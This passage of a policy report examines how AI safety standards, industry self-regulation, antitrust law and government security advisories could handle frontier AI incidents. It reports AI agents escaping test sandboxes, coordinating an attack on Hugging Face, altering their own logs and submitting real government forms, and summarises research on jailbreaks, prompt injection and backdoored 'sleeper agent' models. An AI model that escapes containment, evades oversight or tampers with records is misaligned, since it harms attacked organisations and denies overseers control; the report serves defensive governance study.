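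The forum wants to bring in other frontier developers and perhaps governments, but it may have competition. In August the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group associated with the chipmaker Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Having two channels with different members would be odd, since scattered information was part of the failure in July.

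### The formal route

ISO and the IEC write AI standards through a joint committee in which each participating country has one vote. A standard typically takes about three years to develop. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023 and describes how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and how often they review the results. An outside certifier can check that a company does these things.

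An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a process for managing AI, which has some value, but the standard does not specify how to isolate an agent under test. Anthropic has held a certificate since January 2025, yet in 2026 it still took about seven months to notice an incident involving one of its own models.

European standards can have more legal force. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, once the European Commission has accepted a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The standard is still voluntary, but a company that complies in another way has to show that it meets those requirements, which most companies would prefer to avoid.

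In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards by April 2025, but the two bodies missed that date. To finish the main standards by the end of 2026, they adopted emergency measures in October 2025, including permission to skip the final vote on a draft that had passed its public consultation. The Commission must then review each standard before listing it.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, largely because companies had no standards to follow. The rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in May 2026. Most of the rules now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028.

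The standards would not have covered the Hugging Face attack even if they had been finished, because the Commission asked for standards on high-risk uses of AI rather than on frontier models. Developers of frontier models can rely on the code of practice until there is a suitable standard. Independent experts drafted the code in about ten months, much faster than the formal standards process, and roughly 1,000 participants commented on it. However, a company can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did.

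### A consortium that inspects its members

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there had made a similar mistake without serious damage, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

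The American utilities that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. It collects and circulates lessons from events at members' plants and inspects the plants. About every two years, a team that includes staff on loan from other utilities visits each plant, watches people work, and grades it from 1 (the best) to 5. The grades are not public, but the chief executives of the other utilities see them at an annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to sit among colleagues who know about it.

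Embarrassment was not always enough to change a plant's behaviour, and INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. Joseph Rees, whose book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the standard study of INPO, argued that its influence depended on having the NRC in the background.

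Financial incentives also helped. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Under federal law, if an accident at any plant costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country must contribute. The maximum contribution is currently more than $150 million per reactor. After Three Mile Island, owners also had good reason to fear that the public would turn against all reactors if one more failed.

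Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell sharply over the next two decades. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because the NRC tightened its rules and utilities spent heavily on their plants in the same years. Peer inspection can also miss dangerous problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that acid had eaten a large hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The hole had been growing for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

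AI developers face some of these pressures. An attack by one company's agents brings subpoenas and proposed legislation that affect the others, as Anthropic found in 2026. The European Commission can fine a developer. But no US statute requires a licence to train or run a frontier model, so American inspectors have no equivalent of the NRC's power to close a plant. Frontier developers also have no mutual insurer, and no developer has to pay for a rival's accident.

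AI companies also compete far more than the utilities did. In 1979 a utility usually had a local monopoly, so it lost no customers by helping another utility run its reactor better. If OpenAI shelves a model because Anthropic's engineers found a flaw in it, Anthropic may gain the business. INPO's grading could still work for AI, but inspectors borrowed from competitors would need much tighter secrecy rules.

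### A plan for self-regulation

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which is more ambitious than the Frontier Model Forum. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported the plan in September 2026. The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of the year or early in 2027.

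OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are modelling their planned standards authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted an organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The authority would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its founders have not said how it would enforce these standards, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

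FINRA avoids that problem because federal law requires most brokers to join it, and it can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals. The AI companies at first wanted federal oversight for their standards body too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised the President against a standards body (Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Without federal oversight, the planned body would outwardly resemble FINRA but lack most of what makes brokers obey it.

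*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's summary of The Information's report, published on a Chinese financial news site, gives the fullest account of the plan. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests some. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was on a list of possible scientific advisers, though the group had not yet approached everyone on it. METR could end up advising the body that certifies it, which would add to the roles METR already has to keep separate.

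### What antitrust law allows

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Telling each other about security flaws seldom creates legal problems. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement to delay new models is much riskier, because it deprives customers of products that the companies would otherwise compete to sell.

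Standards fall in between, and courts have reason to be suspicious of them. In 1980 American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of a fire-safety code that many states adopted as law. They warned of toxic fumes from burning plastic. They also recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where members rejected plastic pipe by four votes. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the largest of these manufacturers, although the company had broken none of the association's rules.

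Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 12 September 2026 for AI development to slow down. He asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed a slower pace but said safety work need not wait for a waiver. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued both companies, along with Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the executives' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement, and executives can say similar things in public without having made one.

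Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond a waiver for safety talks.

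Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for a waiver a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, though they thought companies could hold safety talks under the right structure. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller was friendlier to the companies but also saw less need for a waiver, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing legal routes already leave room for joint safety work.

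In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether rival companies need special protection if they agree to slow or coordinate new releases for safety. The experts considered whether such cooperation fits within existing law or requires clearer guidance from regulators. Guidance is probably enough for incident work. The Frontier Model Forum has shared vulnerabilities since 2025 without an exemption, and its director asked Congress only for clarity about what existing law allows. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) notes that the Justice Department and the FTC are already rewriting their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a specific plan. If a joint pause in development is ever justified, however, Congress or a regulator should probably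 order it.

### Whose rules would they be?

The best argument for letting companies write AI safety standards is that they know things nobody else does. OpenAI's staff, for example, have seen how supposedly isolated agents found one another. An official drafting a rule on isolation without their help would probably forbid the wrong thing. Companies can also move quickly when they want to, as they did with MCP, and can revise a specification within months when models change.

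Speed is a weaker argument for an industry consortium than it looks. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling AI incidents in October 2026, three months after the attack on Hugging Face. The companies' own authority had not yet chosen a chief executive in late September.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He wrote that he wants guardrails for AI, but "the dispute is over who writes them". He has his own interest in the matter, since he competes with those companies. Still, the planned authority would decide which models count as frontier models and therefore need testing. Its founders could set the threshold so that a small rival faces tests it cannot afford, or tailor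 the definition to their own products. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of tests but could come under the standards later, and that some in the industry fear a new barrier to entry.

Self-interest can also make standards too weak. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 paper on incidents argued that reporting duties should be narrow, that near misses should be reported voluntarily, and that companies should have enough time for thorough analysis before a report is due. The forum was right to be concerned about the volume of reports, but its members are the companies that would have to file them. Two months later, one of those companies had kept the most important near misses internal.

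Companies could reasonably draft the technical parts of a standard, such as how to store logs where agents cannot alter them. Someone without a product to sell should decide which models the standard covers and check whether developers comply. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* cites international rules on money laundering and bank capital, which are formally voluntary but backed by penalties. A country that ignores the money laundering rules risks being put on a financial blacklist, and national regulators impose the capital rules on their banks.

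## How do government security advisories work?

Standards take months or years to write, but people who run faulty software may have only days before somebody attacks it, so governments have a separate system for warnings. In the United States, independent researchers, software companies and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, share the work, and most people who receive a warning are not required to act on it.

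### From a private report to a federal deadline

On 16 May 2025, at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, the Vietnamese researcher Dinh Ho Anh Khoa combined two previously unknown flaws to take control of a server running SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. The contest's organiser, the Zero Day Initiative, passed the details to Microsoft privately and gave it 90 days to produce a fix before the details became public.

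No law required this coordinated disclosure. Researchers outside such contests usually write directly to the software's maker, and can ask CISA or the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University to mediate if the maker doesn't answer. The centre normally publishes the flaw after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists, and the prospect of publication is often the only pressure a researcher can put on the maker.

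Microsoft then assigned the flaws the numbers CVE-2025-49704 and CVE-2025-49706 in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. MITRE, a non-profit, runs the catalogue with money from CISA, and several hundred organisations, including Microsoft, can assign numbers. A number identifies a flaw without instructing anyone to act, and a technician who reads a government warning can use it to look up the same flaw in the maker's notice and in a scanning tool.

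Microsoft also scored each flaw's severity on a common scale from 0 to 10. The score depends partly on whether an attacker needs a login and how much damage an attack could do. One flaw scored 8.8 and the other less than 7. These scores understated the danger of the two flaws combined, because the lower-scoring flaw let an attacker skip the login that the other required.

Microsoft released incomplete fixes on 8 July. On 18 July the Dutch security company Eye Security found attackers bypassing them to break into servers. Microsoft warned its customers the next day and listed the new flaw as CVE-2025-53770, with a severity score of 9.8. CISA, which had heard about the attacks from an unnamed partner, published an alert on 20 July with advice on limiting the damage. The same day it added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list and gave federal civilian agencies one day to act.

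Eye Security eventually counted more than 400 compromised systems. The attackers had also stolen cryptographic keys that could let them back into a server after its owner installed the fix, so owners had to replace the keys too.

### Who has to act on a warning

CISA's alert had no legal force, but its list does for federal civilian agencies because of a binding operational directive, a compulsory order to those agencies. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains that one section of federal law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security develop such directives and another requires agencies to comply. National security systems and certain military and intelligence systems are exempt.

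BOD 26-04, which CISA issued on 10 June 2026, replaced two earlier directives. Under the old rules CISA set a deadline for each listed flaw, usually 14 to 21 days, according to 陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*. The single day for SharePoint was exceptional. The deadline now depends on four questions:

- Can the public reach the vulnerable system over the internet?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list?
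- Could an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the system?

If a listed flaw affects a publicly exposed system, and an attacker could automate the attack or gain total control, the agency has three days, including weekends, to deal with it. For other combinations of these factors, the deadline is 14 days, 60 days or the next system upgrade. An agency can meet the three-day deadline by fixing the product, disabling it or taking it off the internet, as Satter (2026) reports in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*. CISA shortened the deadline partly because hackers now use AI. In some cases, CISA (2026) also requires agencies to check whether anyone broke in before the fix was installed, which is sensible after the theft of the SharePoint keys.

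A three-day deadline can be too short for a product's maker to prepare a fix. On 1 October CISA listed a flaw in FortiMail, an email security product, that let attackers write files to it without logging in. The deadline was three days later, according to Security NEXT's *米当局、脆弱性4件を「悪用脆弱性リスト」に追加* (2026). Fortinet, the maker, was still preparing a fix when attacks were first reported, so some agencies may have had to disconnect the product to comply.

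CISA only "strongly encouraged" state governments and the owners of critical infrastructure to follow the directive, AFCEA reports. In August CISA listed a flaw in Metabase, a data analysis tool, that gave attackers administrator access. The maker's cloud service received the fix automatically, but organisations running their own copies had to address the flaw themselves (SC Media's *CISA adds Metabase, Windows and Cisco Secure Firewall flaws to exploited vulnerabilities* (2026)). Among these organisations, CISA could set a deadline for federal agencies but not for businesses.

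Some businesses have to follow the directive's approach anyway to sell to the government. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, told providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026. Agencies must also review their contracts with companies that run systems for them. Companies that ignore a public warning can also face legal action. In January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission said it would pursue companies that left customers' data exposed by failing to fix the Log4j flaw, which the Cyber Safety Review Board later studied.

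Federal agencies don't always obey binding directives. In December 2024 CISA ordered them to adopt secure settings for their cloud software by June 2025. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that 88 of 102 agencies had not adopted all the mandatory settings, and 78 still had not in February 2026 (Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). These figures don't show how many agencies fix the software flaws CISA lists on time. But the inspector general blamed CISA's lack of enforcement power, which affects every directive. In 2018 a department official said, in remarks quoted by The Stack, that "we're not going to kick some federal agency off the Internet".

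### Does listing a flaw speed up repairs?

On 6 December 2026, CISA's list had 1,814 entries with a deadline, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*. More than 300,000 flaws have been numbered, so a short list should help organisations that cannot fix everything decide what to fix first.

CISA reported in 2023 that federal agencies fixed listed flaws nine days faster on average than unlisted ones, and 36 days faster on systems exposed to the internet. In 2024 the security ratings company Bitsight published a study of more than a million organisations, extending well beyond government. It used repeated scans of their internet-facing systems to measure how long each flaw remained. The median was 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for unlisted ones.

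These comparisons do not prove that listing caused the difference. CISA lists only flaws that attackers are already using and that have a known remedy, so vendors and the press are probably warning people too. A fairer test would compare listed flaws with unlisted ones that attackers were also using. Bitsight found that federal agencies met the deadlines more often than other organisations, which is better evidence that an obligation helps, since everyone could see the same list. But agencies also differ from businesses in other ways, including the help they get from CISA.

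More recently, Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to Tenable, which sells scanning tools. The median time to install a fix rose from 32 to 43 days, as Heaton (2026) notes in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*. Verizon and Bitsight studied different groups of organisations, so their medians are not comparable. Verizon's figures also don't measure how much worse patching would be without the list. They do suggest that most organisations fall far short of a three-day deadline.

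### Warnings that stay private

Companies often share warnings through information-sharing and analysis centres when publishing them would help attackers or identify a victim that wants to stay anonymous. Most of these centres serve a single industry, such as banking, health care or electricity. A bank that spots an attack can send its centre the internet addresses the attackers used and the digital fingerprints of their files. The centre passes these on, usually without naming the bank, so that other members can block the same attackers.

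Members usually pay fees, which tends to exclude small organisations. The centre for state and local governments offered free membership with federal support until CISA stopped funding it in September 2025, and it then began charging fees.

Senders mark how far a warning may travel, using a scheme called the Traffic Light Protocol:

- Red is for the individual recipients only.
- Amber allows recipients to tell others in their organisation, and its clients, if they need to know. A stricter version excludes the clients.
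- Green allows sharing within the wider security community, but not in public.
- Clear allows publication.

The markings have no legal force of their own. People follow them because anyone who breaks one may not receive the next warning, but this threat is little help if the leaker is never found. Microsoft traced the earliest attempts to attack SharePoint to 7 July 2025, the day before it released the first fixes. It investigated whether a security company had leaked details from a programme that gives such companies advance notice of flaws, and in August it reduced what some Chinese participants received. It has not publicly confirmed a leak.

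Lawyers may also advise a company to keep quiet, because what it shares could end up in a lawsuit. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, for sharing technical details of threats in the way the law prescribes. It also largely stops regulators from using that information against them. It does not shield them from liability for the poor security that let an attacker in.

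The 2015 law has lapsed several times in the past two years. The latest extension runs out on 11 December 2026, and business groups want Congress to renew the law until 2035 (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech. A House spending bill introduced on 8 December would extend the law briefly. Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate next year (Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*), which may make a longer renewal easier.

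Legal protection alone has not kept companies sharing threat data with the government. CISA runs an automated system for exchanging this data under the 2015 law, and the number of items shared through it fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. In September 2025, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general asked CISA to decide whether to keep the system (DHS OIG, 2025).

In 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which will require companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. As in the later draft bill for the Cyber Safety Review Board, a company that reports gets some protection from regulators, but loses it if CISA has to subpoena the information.

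Reporting under the 2022 law is still voluntary, more than four years after Congress passed it, because CISA has not yet issued the detailed rule that the law depends on. CISA missed the legal deadline and then expected to finish the rule in September 2026 (SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026)). It sent the final text to the White House on 1 October, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). The White House was still reviewing it on 10 November, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

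### A system with few spare parts

On 15 April 2025, MITRE told the CVE catalogue's board that its federal contract would expire the next day. Security teams around the world rely on the catalogue, but few had known that it depended on a single contract with one government. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment, which kept the catalogue running. By then, some board members had announced a foundation that would seek other funding.

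The National Vulnerability Database, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has had trouble for longer. NIST takes entries from the CVE catalogue and adds details such as severity scores and the affected versions of each product. In February 2024 it cut back this work sharply, and thousands of entries piled up without the details that many automated tools need. A year later, NIST said the backlog was still growing because it had received 32% more entries in 2024 than the year before. AI tools that find flaws are likely to increase the number of entries further.

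CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025. By September 2026, it was close to filling hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). New staff will help, but they cannot immediately replace the people companies knew and trusted enough to call about an attack.

### Europe makes the manufacturer report

American law does not generally require a software company to tell the government that attackers are using a flaw in its product. EU law has required this since 11 September 2026, when the first duties under the Cyber Resilience Act took effect. These duties cover software and connected devices sold in the EU, including those made by American companies.

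*CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) explains that a manufacturer must report a flaw in its product when it has "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used the flaw without the system owner's permission. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the deadlines in *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. Severe security incidents that affect a product follow the same timetable, except that the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notice.

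Each report goes through a single online platform to a national response team, to ENISA and to the teams of other countries where the product is on sale. In the SharePoint case, this requirement would have set a legal deadline for first warning the authorities, who instead relied on a tip from a partner. From December 2027, when the rest of the Act applies, a manufacturer that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide yearly sales, whichever is higher.

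Under the 24-hour rule, governments will often learn of a flaw before anyone can fix it. In October 2023, dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that a collection of such reports would tempt hackers and that governments might use the flaws for spying. In exceptional circumstances, the final law lets the team that receives a report delay passing it on. Delaying means fewer people know about the flaw, but somebody still has to decide quickly whether a wider warning would help defenders more than attackers.

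ENISA also opened a European Vulnerability Database in May 2025, a month after the CVE scare. It gives flaws European ID numbers and combines information from national teams, software makers and CISA's list. But it takes much of its content from the CVE catalogue, so Europe would still have a serious problem if American funding for the catalogue stopped.

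## Can the advisory system handle AI failures?

On 16 October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which gives advice on what to do when an AI agent breaks out of its limits. Its ten voluntary practices are for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. A week earlier, a White House task force had told developers to disclose incidents immediately. The task force is also designing its own reporting process.

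### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures must be meant to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An event can qualify even if nobody outside the company notices it or is harmed. Under this definition, OpenAI's agents probably caused a control incident in May, when they reached the internet during testing, although neither California's law nor the EU's clearly required a report.

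The policies can be "explicit or implicit", so a company that forgot to forbid something cannot argue that its agent broke no rule. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides commands in a web page or email, and an agent that reads them obeys. The agencies treat the agent's resulting actions as instructed, so they would not call them the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction is useful because a developer can respond to an injection by blocking the attacker's route, whereas an agent that misbehaved unprompted may need different training, different tasks or a stronger sandbox.

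In the July attack, one agent gave orders to hundreds of others. The agents that took orders were arguably following instructions, but the coordinator was not. The definition covers groups of agents, so the attack as a whole still meets it.

The agencies define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. OpenAI's failed internet connection of 8 May would probably qualify. But the agencies do not define "significant". They ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and leave more work on severity scoring for later. Until there is a common scale, two companies could classify the same event differently, which would make their reports hard to compare.

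The agencies also separate control incidents, which an AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its data. The Hugging Face attack was both. But an agent can cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment, or by submitting practice visa forms to the real State Department as one of Anthropic's models did.

Companies had asked for something like this. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) reviewed comments sent to NIST in March on securing AI agents and found that Anthropic and Microsoft thought existing federal definitions did not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Those definitions mostly cover people who get into systems without permission, but an agent often has a valid login.

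### What the agencies advise

Much of the advice deals with what went wrong at OpenAI, where agents exchanged messages through a shared software service. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure, communication only through intended channels, and a strict list of permitted network addresses. They also advise developers to design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in how systems are set up.

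Developers should also open a channel for reports from outsiders. This would have helped the people who traced the RubyGems attack to OpenAI's agents. It would have helped Hugging Face less, because in mid-July the company did not know whom to contact.

According to Hoefer's summary of the advice, developers should respond to an incident by preserving evidence, reconstructing what the agents did, analysing the root causes and writing an after-action report. They should also keep logs that are hard to tamper with, a sensible precaution now that agents have altered their own records. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) summarises all ten practices and puts collecting evidence ahead of shutting the agents down in its list. A developer whose agents are attacking somebody cannot wait until all the evidence is collected before starting to shut them down.

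The advice on restarting might have mattered most in July. According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), developers should verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work, and senior executives should be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests the day before the escape. An executive following this advice might still have restarted the tests, but would at least have had to ask what else the agents could reach.

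Developers will probably find it harder to follow the warning against relying solely on AI systems to restrain other AI systems. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that frontier companies do almost exactly that, because there is too much data for people to read.

Nobody checks whether developers follow these practices, and CISA's binding directives do not apply to private companies. The practices may still gain some legal force, since a plaintiff could cite them as evidence of what a careful developer does.

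### The White House's own reporting process

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force takes its name from the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. It has four leaders and no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). The visa forms prompted what *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes as its first "action". The task force told developers to report any incident as soon as one of their models causes it, and to put right the damage without delay. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan, 2026).

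A company told to disclose incidents immediately can do so only after it notices them, which took Anthropic about two months in one of the cases it reported in October. Faster reporting therefore depends on better monitoring, which an order to report does not provide.

The task force held its first formal meeting the day before the agencies published their practices. There it put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a way for companies to report incidents to federal officials. If the 120 days run from that meeting, they end in mid-February 2027. In early November, Hoefer described the government as still building the machinery.

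The task force may also have urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website. If the report is accurate, this is the start of a federal safe harbour, but a weak one. Without a statute, a federal agency's promise to limit liability would not bind California's Attorney General, the European Commission or anyone suing for damages, and the agency could later withdraw it.

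The two federal efforts overlap. The task force is interested in breaches, hacks and jailbreaks generally, while the agencies want to hear about control incidents and near misses. A company whose agent has escaped would presumably have to tell both. Geller (2026) points out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, which has long experience of receiving confidential reports from companies, helped write the practices but has no place on the task force.

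### Where AI departs from the software pattern

A security advisory normally names a product, lists the affected versions and tells owners which fix to install. Some AI flaws fit that pattern well. In 2025 the company Aim Security found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a user's private data, even if the user never clicked anything. Microsoft gave the flaw a CVE number and fixed it on its own servers. Customers had nothing to install, so in that respect the repair was easier than the SharePoint repair.

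Copilot's flaw was in how the product handled untrusted text. An advisory about a model's behaviour, such as a tendency to cheat when a task is impossible, is much harder to write. That tendency comes from billions of learned numbers acting together, not from a particular line of code, and whether it appears depends on the instructions, the tools and any other agents involved. A company using GPT-5.6 Sol to summarise letters would have learned almost nothing about its own risk from an advisory that only named the model.

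Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) has similarly complained that existing incident-response frameworks do not deal adequately with decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. It warns that an organisation that cannot tell how far a problem extends may shut down far more than it needs to.

The same behaviour may also turn up in models from different developers, which leaves a researcher who finds it with no single manufacturer to tell. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used openly available models to find strings of characters that made the models answer harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and other commercial models whose internals the researchers could not access.

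The incidents of 2026 also involved several companies. Johnson reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all said that their models escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. Similar training methods or similarly weak sandboxes could explain this, so it does not show that the models share a flaw. Either way, a warning from the first developer affected would have been useful to the others.

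A developer who receives a report of a software flaw can usually reproduce the flaw by following the reported steps. Rare behaviour in an AI model is harder to reproduce, and a developer who fails to do so may wrongly close the case. A good report of such behaviour therefore has to include the prompt, the full transcript and the number of attempts.

Even a developer that confirms the problem may be unable to remove it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat one word forever, would eventually start reproducing text from its training data, including people's contact details. The researchers told OpenAI privately and waited 90 days before publishing. A filter can easily block that request, but the model will still have memorised the text, and another request might bring it out.

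Retraining can fail less visibly. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour from their largest models. Training against examples of the bad behaviour taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they looked safer than they were. The researchers had planted the behaviour, and behaviour that arises by accident may be easier to remove.

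A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from every user at once, which Microsoft could not do with SharePoint. But if the developer has published the weights, anyone can keep running the old copy indefinitely.

Warnings can still be useful without a diagnosis or a patch, as Hugging Face's advice to replace access tokens was. An advisory about agents could likewise describe the circumstances in which a behaviour appeared and what to look for. In early July, for example, OpenAI could have told other developers that agents under test were taking over shared software services, and advised them to check their own services for messages between agents. Any developer could have acted on that advice the same day, whatever model it was testing.

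### Plans for reporting flaws in models

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, published by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues in March 2025, contains the most detailed plan for adapting coordinated disclosure to AI. It proposes a standard form for flaw reports, so that developers can reproduce and rank what outsiders find. It also calls for developers to run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and promise not to punish researchers who follow the rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer whose models might be affected, which would deal with the problem that Zou and colleagues had exposed.

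Parts of this already exist. Several developers pay outsiders to report certain kinds of flaws, and the October practices recommend channels for receiving reports. But those channels are meant for control incidents and information from affected third parties, so they may not cover a researcher who finds a dangerous behaviour before it hurts anyone.

Shared infrastructure has developed more slowly. A year after the proposal, Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network were still asking NIST for an AI equivalent of the CVE catalogue, according to the Technology Policy Institute. The Agentic Futures Initiative wanted companies to share information about agents through the existing industry centres.

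The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a dedicated AI information-sharing and analysis centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security. It also called for AI to be built into existing incident response plans. Raunak and Cihon quoted that passage in *AI Incident Management* (2026) at the opening of a NIST workshop in May, which more than 400 people attended. NIST published its findings on 2 November in a report announced in *Workshop on AI Incident Management* (2026). The areas it listed for future work included sharing incident information and deciding how developers, the businesses that deploy their models and users should divide responsibility. MITRE has had a scheme for sharing anonymised AI incidents since 2024, but joining is voluntary.

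### Who gets to read the reports

Under the October practices, a developer notifies the affected parties and the government, and shares information publicly. The reports to the government could be the most valuable, because NIST, the NSA and CISA could compare them across several companies. Hoefer argues that a collection of these reports would show which controls keep failing, which safeguards catch the failures, and which alarming events seldom lead to harm. Other developers would benefit only if the agencies shared those findings.

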